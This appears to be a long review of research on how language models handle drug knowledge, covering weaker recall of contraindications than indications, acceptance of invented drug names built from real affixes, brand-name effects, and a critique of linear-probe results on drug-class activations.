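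This count treats any warning as a contraindication. In the sample the annotators read, only 10% to 11% of the sentences about contraindications were outright prohibitions, and more than 80% were warnings. For example, PrimeKG lists heart attack as a contraindication of the painkiller ketorolac, but the matching label sentence warns that non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs as a class raise the risk of heart attacks. That sentence describes a harm the drug may cause, not a condition in which nobody should take it. When the researchers accepted only prohibitions, labels stated 18.9% of indications and 2.2% of contraindications, and the odds ratio rose to 10.3.

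The label's even balance therefore depends on counting warnings. The comparison with Wikipedia and PubMed still holds, because the same rule applied to all three, but it concerns safety information in general more than contraindications in the strict sense. The label's "Contraindications" section mentioned only 2.6% of the PrimeKG contraindications, and most of the label's other mentions were in boxed warnings, precautions and lists of side effects.

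### Answering from memory

Rayeed and colleagues tested whether models have a similar gap, using 600 facts of each kind and five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The model had to complete a phrase such as "X is a drug used to treat the disease called" or "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have". Its options were the correct disease and four others picked at random, so guessing would score 20%. The researchers counted the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer.

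| Parameters | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications and 5.0 on contraindications, which stayed close to chance throughout.

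Two features of the test probably widen this gap. The contraindication prompt is worded as a prohibition, but most of the facts behind it are warnings. A model could have learned that ketorolac raises the risk of heart attacks and still not favour "heart attack" as the end of the prompt. The wrong options are also chosen at random, which may make the indication questions easier. A model that recognises a drug as an antibiotic can pick out the only infection among five diseases without having learned that the drug treats that infection.

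A harder version replaced most of the random options with diseases closely related to the right answer and added a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The researchers gave 450 indication questions and 406 contraindication questions to OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Granite-3.1-8B from IBM, and two of the Qwen models.

| Model | Indications: correct | Contraindications: correct | Contraindications: wrong | Contraindications: abstained |
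|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

All four models did worse on contraindications, but they failed in different ways. OLMo-2 had the best score but still gave wrong answers to almost two in three questions. Granite had the worst score, mainly because it often abstained, but it gave the fewest wrong answers. "I don't know" is safer for a patient asking about a dangerous condition than the name of the wrong disease, so ranking these models by accuracy would put Granite last even though it is the safest.

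Some answers were marked wrong only because they didn't match the answer key. Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, carries a prominent warning that it can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. PrimeKG lists the disease as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". Qwen2.5-7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" and got no credit, although the label's warning covers myasthenia gravis in general.

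### Does training text explain the gap?

Rayeed and colleagues suggest that models do badly on contraindications because these rarely appeared in their training data. Other research makes this plausible. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) counted how often medical abbreviations appear with their meanings in public training collections. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 with models' accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple formula that uses only counts from training text and can match fairly weak language models on multiple-choice questions about diagnosis.

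Language that matters in a hospital can be rare in training text. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, the abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears 10,766 times in one set of hospital discharge notes, but appears with that meaning only 12 times in Dolma, a public training collection of about three trillion tokens. Frequent text can also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found 144,493 mentions of a leading journal of medical reviews in Dolma, and suggests that frequent mentions may embed old findings more firmly in a model.

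Researchers often measure how familiar a drug is by counting how often its name appears. Chen and colleagues did this to choose common and rare drugs for their study of misleading letters, and name frequency may also affect how much a model relies on affixes. But a drug's indications and contraindications share the same name, so name frequency cannot explain why a model learns one kind of fact and not the other. To explain that, researchers have to count how often each fact appears.

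Rayeed and colleagues do this only indirectly, by checking whether Wikipedia mentions each fact in their test. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results were as follows.

| Kind of fact | Accuracy if Wikipedia mentions it | Accuracy if Wikipedia omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | 84.2% (101 facts) | 42.9% (499 facts) |
| Contraindications | 40.0% (40 facts) | 26.2% (560 facts) |

The model is more accurate on facts that Wikipedia mentions, for both indications and contraindications, as the explanation predicts. But it is much less accurate on contraindications whether or not Wikipedia mentions the fact, so mentions cannot account for most of the gap. Suppose Wikipedia mentioned as many contraindications as indications, 101 instead of 40, and the accuracies in the table stayed the same. The model's overall score on contraindications would rise from about 27.1% to 28.5%, closing 1.4 points of a gap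 of nearly 23.

This doesn't refute the explanation, because recording only whether Wikipedia states a fact is a crude measure of a model's training text. An article may give a drug's main use in its first sentence and mention a danger once in a long list, and other websites may repeat the use thousands of times. The 40.0% figure also comes from 16 correct answers out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The researchers acknowledge that the link between training text and the gap in the models is so far only a correlation. They propose counting how often each fact appears in OLMo-2's training text, which is public. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra sentences about contraindications, and compare their answers.

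### Giving the model a drug label

To test whether missing text is the cause, Rayeed and colleagues repeated the harder questions with a passage of up to 1,800 characters from the drug's Wikipedia article and PubMed abstracts. When the passage mentioned the right disease, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved by an average of 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. They conclude that models use written safety facts just as well as written benefits.

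Even with such a passage, the models answered only 38% to 55% of contraindication questions correctly, compared with 85% to 91% of indication questions. The passage eliminated about half of the failures on indications and about a fifth of those on contraindications. The models still chose "Not enough information to tell" for 41.6% of the contraindication questions, compared with 5.8% of the indication questions. Some of these answers may reflect sensible caution, if the passage contained a warning and the question asked for a prohibition. Missing text still cannot be the whole problem, because the models had the relevant text.

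The researchers also tried routing questions to different sources by type. Indication questions kept the passage from Wikipedia and PubMed, while contraindication questions got a passage from the FDA label instead. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the 211 where it did not, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The net gain across both groups was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 6.6. Accuracy on indication questions would have fallen by 6.6 points if they had used the label too.

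Across all 726 questions, the models answered 43.8% correctly with routing, hardly more than the 43.1% they got right from memory. The more useful change was a fall in wrong answers from 30.8% to 16.8%, as the models abstained more. Almost all of this reduction came from giving the models any passage at all, since the Wikipedia and PubMed passages alone lowered wrong answers to 16.9%.

Routing would be harder in a working product, because the researchers built each passage around mentions of the known answer and already knew which questions were about contraindications. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of passage matters. Its 17,223 questions, developed with FDA reviewers, cover 700 drug labels and many kinds of information besides contraindications. On questions that a single section could answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 34% from memory, 55% with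 the whole label and 81% with exactly the right passage. A label averages about 7,700 tokens, and much of the benefit disappeared when the model had to find the passage itself. The leading models also tended to decline questions that the label did answer.

The label's wording may also be an obstacle. In *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, Andrikyan and colleagues (2022) examined 474 labels because unclear contraindications can endanger patients and are hard to build into decision-support software.

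Some newer systems search official records as part of answering. One is DrugClaw, which Wang, Li and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and describe in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026). It can query 57 drug-information sources, including FDA labels. It answered more accurately and cited primary sources more often than five alternatives, one of which was GPT-5 answering directly. The comparison favored DrugClaw, because the researchers wrote the main set of questions from records they had retrieved with its own tools. They also do not report contraindications separately in their main results, so the comparison doesn't show whether this kind of search closes the gap.

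### Stronger models

Rayeed and colleagues tested only small models, all from 2024. The closest comparable study of stronger models is *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which also took its facts from PrimeKG but covered only psychiatric conditions.

| Model | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 37.8% |
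| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 31.8% |

The scores combine two-option and four-option questions, so guessing would score between 25% and 50%. None of the five models clearly beat chance on contraindications. The gap seems to extend beyond small models, but the answer key has the same weakness as before, since it gives no credit to a model that treats a PrimeKG "contraindication" as only a warning. The models also had to reply with a single letter, and Liu and colleagues caution that some low scores may reflect a failure to follow this format.

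Other tests suggest that capable models can do much better. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 91% on a two-way test of drug–disease relationships. The other general-purpose models did poorly, and Qwen often answered "indication" when it had no explicit knowledge of a contraindication. That default is dangerous because it can lead a model to recommend a drug that it doesn't know is contraindicated.

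Written answers to clinical questions are closer to real use than multiple-choice tests. *WHBench* (2026), an evaluation of leading models on women's health, found that the share of answers showing proper awareness of contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3% across models. This wide range is evidence against a fixed limit that all models inherit from their training text. In *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and the medical chatbot OpenEvidence identified every primary contraindication in a small set of invented cases. Those cases followed a standard guideline, so a model that handles them well could still miss a rare danger that appears only in the middle of a drug's label.

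## Experiments with altered and invented drug names

The tests described so far used real drugs, whose names often indicate their class. Mo and colleagues also tested invented names to see how much models infer from affixes alone, and they altered real names to see whether models process those the same way.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

The researchers began with the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives a class definition and an example drug for each. They left out two drugs with irregular names and invented two names for each of the other 653. One kept the real affix but replaced the stem, so ampicillin became dimicillin. The other also replaced the affix, giving dimiglimto.

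The invented stems are pronounceable, match the real stems in length, and appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The researchers also searched Google for each invented drug name and found no medicine with that spelling in the first ten results.

Ten models then did two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the question was "What is dimicillin?" and the options were the definition of the class that the affix marks, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, the models answered questions such as whether dimicillin is effective for bacterial infections. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real. It agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of 300 answers but identified only 84% of those they had marked as treating the drug as real, so the study's acceptance rates are probably a little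 low.

### Which models accepted invented drugs

In both tasks, a real affix made models more likely to treat an invented name as a drug. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, than in models with 7 billion parameters. The larger models have probably learned the affixes better.

In the open-ended task, two medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, over-generalised most. They often accepted fully invented words as well as real drugs and invented drugs with a real affix. Mo and colleagues studied Meditron3 and two general models more closely, and combining the results for each model gives these overall rates.

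| Model | Real drugs: chose the right definition | Invented stem, real affix: chose the affix's definition | Real drugs: treated as real | Invented stem, real affix: treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

Meditron3 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra medical training, so comparing the last two rows shows roughly what that training did. Meditron3's acceptance rate was 12 points higher than Qwen's for real drugs and 35 points higher for invented ones. The training seems to have made the model more likely to accept any name as a medicine, and worse at telling real drugs from invented ones. This is only one pair of models, and other medical training might work better.

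OLMo had the opposite weakness and failed to treat almost half of the real drugs as real. Many drugs on the list are obscure, and 122 of the 653 names occur fewer than 100 times in OLMo's training text.

The open-ended questions mention a disease, which hints at the drug's class, so Mo and colleagues also asked only "What is dimicillin?" Models still described it as a medicine, and did the same for everyday words with a real drug affix, such as "tablecillin". In these tests, Meditron3 was again the most likely to accept the invented names, and OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of OLMo that reasons before it answers, was the least likely.

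Mo and colleagues tested each affix with ten invented stems on OLMo and Qwen. Affixes for cancer drugs that inhibit a particular protein, such as PARP or MEK, had the strongest effects, perhaps because these classes are so narrowly defined. It is less clear how many affixes work regardless of the stem. In the main text the researchers write that few do, but in an appendix they describe stable effects as widespread.

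When models were asked to think through the evidence before answering, they accepted fewer invented drugs but also rejected slightly more real ones. Part of the improvement therefore came from general caution rather than a better ability to tell real drugs from invented ones. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee good performance, since HuatuoGPT-o1 reasons before it answers and was among the worst models in the open-ended task.

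### Sound inference, unsound confidence

A model that links dimicillin with penicillins may not be making a mistake. Affixes exist to signal class, and users regularly ask models about real drugs that got their names after training ended. A model needs to use affixes to give a good answer when a patient asks about a new drug ending in -cillin. It would say that it doesn't recognise the name, but that the ending suggests a penicillin, so anyone with a penicillin allergy should check with a pharmacist before taking it.

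The error is treating an unknown drug as a known one. The affix may justify a guess about dimicillin's class, but not claims about clinical trials or side effects. Mo and colleagues checked every claim in 70 answers that had treated an invented drug as real. In 22 answers, all the claims could be traced to real drugs, and in another 33, some could. The answers often presented the invented drug as another name for a real one and gave it that drug's properties. In the remaining 15 answers, no claim matched a real drug.

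The study's main tests don't fully distinguish a reasonable guess from false confidence. The multiple-choice task had no option such as "unfamiliar, but probably a penicillin", and a model cannot rule out that an unfamiliar drug exists. In the open-ended task, the judge was told to count any discussion of the name in a medical context as acceptance, so it might have marked the careful answer about a penicillin allergy as an error.

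To measure how often such careful answers occurred, a judge looked for any sign of doubt in the answers that treated a name as real. A statement that the model was guessing from the affix counted as doubt.

| Model | Doubt about real drugs | Doubt about invented stem, real affix | Doubt about fully invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Meditron3-7B | 41.9% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
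| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 27.1% | 33.8% |

Gemini almost never expressed doubt once it had accepted a name, so very few of its acceptances were careful guesses. The other two models hedged more, but about as often for real drugs as for invented ones, so their hedging would not help a patient tell them apart. The table excludes answers that rejected the drug, so it doesn't measure how often the models were cautious overall.

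### Separating the affix from the stem in a real name

An invented name shows that an affix can produce an answer, but a model may process a real name differently. For each real drug, Mo and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the name, using R for a real part and N for an invented one, with the stem first. Ampicillin is RR, dimicillin is NR, a name such as ampiglimto is RN, and dimiglimto is NN. For each version they recorded a probability p. In the multiple-choice task, p is the probability of the correct definition. In the open-ended task, it is the probability that the model answers "Yes" and not "No" to a question about the drug. Four quantities follow:

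Total signal = p(RR) − p(NN)

Affix signal = p(NR) − p(NN)

Stem signal = p(RN) − p(NN)

Holistic signal = p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)

The holistic signal appears only when the real stem and affix occur together. Dividing the affix, stem and holistic signals by their total gives three scores that add up to 1. The researchers repeated this with ten sets of invented parts per drug and averaged the results. Two imaginary drugs show how the scores differ.

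| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| p(RR), real name | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| p(NR), real affix only | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| p(RN), real stem only | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| p(NN), neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Affix score | 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71 | 0.05 ÷ 0.70 = 0.07 |
| Stem score | 0.10 ÷ 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.05 ÷ 0.70 = 0.07 |
| Holistic score | 0.10 ÷ 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86 |

The model gives the same answer for drug A and drug B with the same probability. When only the affix is real and the rest of the name is invented, most of that probability remains for drug A, but almost none remains for drug B.

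Mo and colleagues put a drug in the "no signal" group if its total signal was not reliably above 0.1. Otherwise they classed it by its highest score, or as "mixed" if its two highest scores were less than 0.1 apart. Moderate changes to these cut-offs did not alter the overall pattern.

| Group | OLMo, multiple choice | Qwen, multiple choice | Meditron3, multiple choice | OLMo, open-ended | Qwen, open-ended | Meditron3, open-ended |
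|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affix-dependent | 120 | 206 | 204 | 80 | 110 | 39 |
| Holistic | 115 | 157 | 152 | 172 | 187 | 97 |
| Stem-dependent | 11 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 60 | 23 |
| Mixed | 23 | 31 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 20 |
| No signal | 384 | 250 | 242 | 334 | 258 | 474 |

Between 18% and 32% of the 653 drugs were affix-dependent in the multiple-choice task, compared with 6% to 17% in the open-ended one. The difference makes sense because an affix usually indicates a drug's class but is a weaker clue to whether the drug suits a particular disease. The affix scores were not significantly related to whether the tokenizer split the name between the stem and the affix.

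"No signal" was the largest group throughout, but drugs fell into it for more than one reason. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo picked the right definition for only 21% of its no-signal drugs, so it evidently did not recognise most of them. In the open-ended task, Meditron3 treated 83% of its 474 no-signal drugs as real, but it also accepted invented words so often that the real name made little difference.

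A drug counts as "affix-dependent" if its affix is enough for the model to produce the answer, but the model may also know a great deal about the drug. A model that knew every fact about ampicillin and also knew what -cillin means would give dimicillin's class almost as confidently as ampicillin's, so ampicillin would count as affix-dependent. Mo and colleagues' counts support the claim that the affix alone would have been enough to identify the class for up to a third of these drugs. This is narrower than their conclusion that much of what looks like pharmacological knowledge is extrapolation from word parts.

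On the class question, the models were about as accurate for affix-dependent drugs as for holistic ones. OLMo chose the right definition for 74% of affix-dependent drugs and 76% of holistic ones, and Qwen did slightly better on the affix-dependent group. In the open-ended task, all three models scored higher on holistic drugs, by 3 to 17 points. That score measures only whether the model treated a real drug as real, not whether its medical advice was correct.

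The researchers also repeated the analysis with names that combined invented stems and real affixes. In the multiple-choice task, 58% to 70% of the affix-dependent drugs remained affix-dependent. In the open-ended task, all 653 fell into the no-signal group in all three models. An affix can raise the average chance that a model accepts an invented drug, but in this task it did not produce a reliable signal for any single name.

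### Antazoline and naphazoline

The names antazoline and naphazoline both end in -azoline, but antazoline is an antihistamine and naphazoline narrows blood vessels. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo whether antazoline was effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy, it described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels. It recommended antihistamines instead, even though antazoline is one, and advised against antazoline for people with high blood pressure, a warning that applies to naphazoline.

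Antazoline's affix score in this task was 2.27 and its holistic score was −1.52. An affix score above 1 means that, on average, OLMo favored "Yes" more strongly for invented names ending in -azoline than for antazoline itself. This fits the idea that OLMo had learned more about the ending than about the drug. Alternatively, OLMo may have confused antazoline with naphazoline because some eye drops contain both. A model could confuse two drugs that often appear in the same sentence even if their names had nothing in common.

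OLMo's answer about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43, had similar problems. It attributed the targets and trial results of other -ciclib drugs to seliciclib and concluded that the drug could be effective in some cases of advanced breast cancer. It also called seliciclib "ABT-199", a code name for venetoclax. Venetoclax is a leukaemia drug without the -ciclib ending, so the affix does not account for every error in the answer.

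Mo and colleagues contrast these cases with minocycline, an antibiotic, and zolpidem, a sleeping pill. Both had high holistic scores, and they judge that OLMo described both correctly. But the zolpidem answer mentioned an extended-release product called "Zolpimistine", which appears to be made up. Four chosen examples can illustrate how the model attaches one drug's facts to another, but they can't show how often this happens or whether a high affix score predicts it.

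### Rare and common drugs

A model needs a drug's affix less when the drug appears often in its training text. To test this, Mo and colleagues counted how often each real drug name occurs in OLMo's training text. They then calculated rank correlations between these counts and the three scores, leaving out the no-signal drugs.

| Score | Correlation with frequency, multiple choice (269 drugs) | Correlation with frequency, open-ended (319 drugs) |
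|---|---|---|
| Affix | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Stem | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| Holistic | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Holistic scores were higher for common drugs in both tasks. Affix scores were lower for common drugs in the multiple-choice task, and stem scores were lower for them in the open-ended task. The other two correlations were not statistically significant. The significant correlations remained after the researchers adjusted for how confidently OLMo recognised the real name, so its greater confidence about common drugs does not fully explain them.

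All of the correlations are weak, and a drug's frequency is a poor predictor of how the model will process its name. The rows are also not independent evidence, because the three scores add up to 1 and a rise in one forces a fall in at least one of the others. The direction still matters in practice because models rely on affixes most with less common drugs, which users are also least able to check from experience.

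OLMo's developers have released copies of the model from different stages of training. Mo and colleagues used these copies to test 50 holistic and 50 affix-dependent drugs, measuring how strongly the model associated each name with the right class definition over an unrelated one. The model began to favour the right class earlier for the affix-dependent drugs, and for invented names with the same affixes, than for the holistic drugs. OLMo apparently learned what the affixes mean before it learned much about individual drugs.

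### How often models mention the affix

If models rely on affixes, we might expect their explanations to mention them. Mo and colleagues gave three models the names of 70 affix-dependent drugs and an invented counterpart for each, and asked them to choose a definition for each name and explain the choice. Two annotators checked whether each explanation mentioned the affix.

| Model | Real drugs: right definition | Of these, mentioned the affix | Invented counterparts: affix's definition | Of these, mentioned the affix |
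|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3-7B | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

For real drugs, only 7 of 172 explanations mentioned the affix. Mo and colleagues regard the explanations as rationalisations after the fact, but that is hard to establish from real drugs alone. Someone explaining why ampicillin is an antibiotic would normally describe what it does, not how its name is spelled, even if the spelling brought the answer to mind.

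The invented drugs are stronger evidence, because the affix was the only informative thing about them. Meditron3 chose the affix's definition 42 times but mentioned the affix in only two of its explanations. In the other 40, it gave reasons that could not have been based on knowledge of the drug. OLMo, by contrast, mentioned the affix in almost half of its cases. A pharmacist therefore can't use a model's explanation to tell whether an answer was based on knowledge of the drug or was a guess. Mo and colleagues also traced the affix signal inside the models by activation patching, which doesn't depend on the models' explanations.

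### Pokémon, snow and other misleading names

A name can mislead a model without containing a drug affix. Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, studied whether language models can recognise fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, models mistook the names of Pokémon, the characters of a Japanese game franchise, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Nobody created those names to signal a drug class, so knowledge of affixes is unlikely to be the main cause. The list probably contributes, because a reader expects every entry to be a medicine.

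Invented medical terms can have the same effect in ordinary questions. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a single made-up term could trigger a detailed, confident answer. A short safety reminder in the prompt cut such errors nearly in half but, like step-by-step reasoning, left many in place.

The names of traditional Chinese medicines often mention an ingredient but do not follow a scheme like WHO's. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), named after a product that contains no snow, tested eight models on the ingredients of 220 formulations drawn at random from China's official pharmacopoeia. All eight gave wrong answers for most of the products. BianCang, a model specialised in Chinese medicine, replied that saiga horn capsules contain saiga horn, which is true but leaves out the other nine ingredients.

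Li and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on names, but they support this with examples and did not count how many errors followed a name's literal meaning. In some of their clearest results, the models seem instead to have listed common ingredients when they hadn't learned what a product contained. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 products, but BianCang listed it for 153. Another specialised model, HuatuoGPT2, listed ten ingredients for a tablet made only of tea leaves, and when the researchers suggested it was made of tea, the model answered that it was not. An experiment that gave the same product different names, as Mo and colleagues did with drugs, would show how much the name itself affects the answers.

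The researchers also gave the models a product and a list of ingredients, and asked whether the two matched. Half of the lists were correct, and in the others the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients. Four models scored 50% because they answered "yes" every time. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 71%. It rejected every false list but also more than half of the correct ones.

One of the models that always answered "yes", a Chinese version of Llama 3, improved from 50% to 82% when it was given relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia. It still accepted every true list, but it also accepted about 39 of the 110 false ones, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a patient with an allergy. All of these models are small or old, so their scores are of historical interest, but looking up the ingredients is still an obvious remedy for a misleading name.

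### Brand and generic names

Swapping a drug's brand and generic names changes the spelling but not the drug. It can also add or remove an affix, since brand names are not supposed to contain them. For *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues made such swaps in questions from two standard medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA, to create the RABBITS collection. Doctors helped match the names. The models' accuracy fell after the swaps, although the correct answers had not changed.

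One proposed explanation for the lower scores after drug names were swapped is that models had memorised some of the questions. Public collections of training text contained many of the test questions, so a model could have memorised a question in its original wording and lost that advantage when the drug's name changed. Failure to recognise the names is a less likely cause, since Chen and colleagues report that models can match brand and generic names almost perfectly. If memorisation is the cause, the original scores were too high, and the scores after the swaps are a better measure of the models' knowledge. Invented names also help avoid this problem, because no model can have memorised a question about dimicillin.

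Brand names still influence more recent systems. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they would have raised costs substantially. This failure differs from the one Gallifant and colleagues found, because a model may correctly identify two products as containing the same drug and still recommend the better-known brand.

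Newer models have also been tested on identifying the ingredients of brand-name products. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Most gave only brand names, so the models had to supply the active ingredients from memory. Each model read every prescription three times, for 600 runs per model.

| Model | Invented drugs and wrong active ingredients | Average per run |
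|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.92 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.74 |

Somil and colleagues found that models more often gave the wrong ingredients for a real entry than listed a drug that was not on the page. They counted synonyms and different salts of the same drug as correct, so these errors were not just differences in wording. Muse Spark made the fewest of these errors, but partly because it answered less often, leaving more legible fields blank than any other model.

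The researchers attribute most of these errors to gaps in pharmacological knowledge. Handwriting makes that hard to confirm, because a model that misreads one brand name as another may give the correct ingredient for the wrong product. The counts also don't give an error rate per medicine, since prescriptions list different numbers of drugs. Repeating the test with typed brand names would show how many errors came from misreading rather than guessing.

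## Linear probes: what can be read from a model's activations

A model's explanations of its answers about drugs don't reliably show what it has learned. Linear probes instead predict drug classes and other labels directly from the model's activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish alpha-agonists, which activate certain adrenaline receptors, from alpha-antagonists, which block them. They run the model on many texts about both classes and label each recorded activation 1 for agonists or 0 for antagonists. For an activation x, a logistic probe then computes

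p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The term w · x means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is about an agonist. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for agonists and close to 0 for antagonists. The language model itself does not change.

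For example, if an activation had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, and the probe's weights were 3 and −2 with a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3. This gives p = 0.79, so the probe would label the text "agonist".

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B contain 4,096 numbers each. With only a few hundred examples, a probe with that many weights can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so researchers test it on examples not used in training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part.

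How to interpret a high score depends on which examples the researchers held out for testing. A probe tested on new sentences about the same drugs may only have learned to recognise those drugs. To score well on new drugs, it must rely on something that members of the class share, although that could be an affix in their names.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, offer another check. Researchers assign each drug name a random label, keep it the same in every sentence where the name appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because these labels have no pharmacological meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising names. An accuracy of 95% on real classes would be weak evidence that the activations encode drug class if the probe also scored 94% on random labels.

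Even a probe that passes these checks cannot show that the model uses the information. For example, a probe could probably detect from an activation whether a drug name was capitalized, even if capitalization has no effect on the model's advice.

### Opposite drug classes

Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes on two of the models from their two-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B. They chose two pairs of classes with opposite effects: alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, and central nervous system stimulants and depressants. They included the second pair to guard against results that depended on particular tokens.

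For each class, the researchers generated 300 two-choice questions, such as "Which compound belongs to the class of adrenergic alpha-agonists?", and varied the position of the class name. They ran the model on the whole question but kept only the activations for the tokens of the class name. One kind of probe received the activation of a single token, and the other received the sum of the activations for all the tokens in the name.

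The summed probes were almost perfect at every layer, and the single-token probes did much worse. The researchers also took activations from before the first layer, where the model has only looked up each token's embedding.

| Model | Pair of classes | Single token: training | Single token: held out | Sum of tokens: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpha-agonists, alpha-antagonists | 53.2% | 52.0% | 100% |
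| Llama-3.1-8B | Stimulants, depressants | 63.8% | 62.9% | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Alpha-agonists, alpha-antagonists | 59.1% | 55.2% | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Stimulants, depressants | 66.8% | 63.7% | 100% |

Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread across the tokens of its name and is already present in the embeddings.

### Why the perfect score means little

Every question about alpha-agonists contains the phrase "adrenergic alpha-agonists". Before the first layer of a Llama model, a token's activation doesn't depend on its position or the surrounding text, so the sum for that phrase is the same list of numbers in all 300 questions. The same is true of "adrenergic alpha-antagonists", so the 600 examples contain only two distinct points, each repeated 300 times.

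A linear probe can always separate two different points, so it can score 100% on a dataset made up of copies of two phrases with different activations. Cross-validation does not help, because every held-out example is a copy of one in the training set. The probe would also score 100% on "red bicycles" and "green bicycles", or on the original phrases in an untrained model with random embeddings. A control task would reveal the problem, since a probe could learn random labels for the two phrases just as easily.

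The single-token results are weak because the two names in each pair consist mostly of the same tokens, and a token that occurs equally often in both classes cannot indicate either one. The paper does not list the tokens, but a plausible split reproduces Llama's scores. "Depressants" might become "depress" and "ants", and "stimulants" "stim", "ul" and "ants". With "central", "nervous" and "system", the names would have five and six tokens and share four.

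The probe is right half the time on a shared token, whatever label it gives. It can get the other three tokens right, so its accuracy over all 11 can reach (3 + 4) ÷ 11 = 63.6%. If the two alpha names have eight and nine tokens and differ only by an added "ant", the same calculation gives (1 + 8) ÷ 17 = 52.9%.

The same reasoning gives the highest possible AUC, calculated here over pairs of tokens from opposite classes. If two names have m and n tokens and share s of them, the maximum is 1 − s²/(2mn).

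| | Alpha-agonists, alpha-antagonists | Stimulants, depressants |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed number of tokens in each name | 8 and 9 | 6 and 5 |
| Assumed number of shared tokens | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted accuracy | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| Llama's accuracy, training and held-out results combined | 52.9% | 63.6% |
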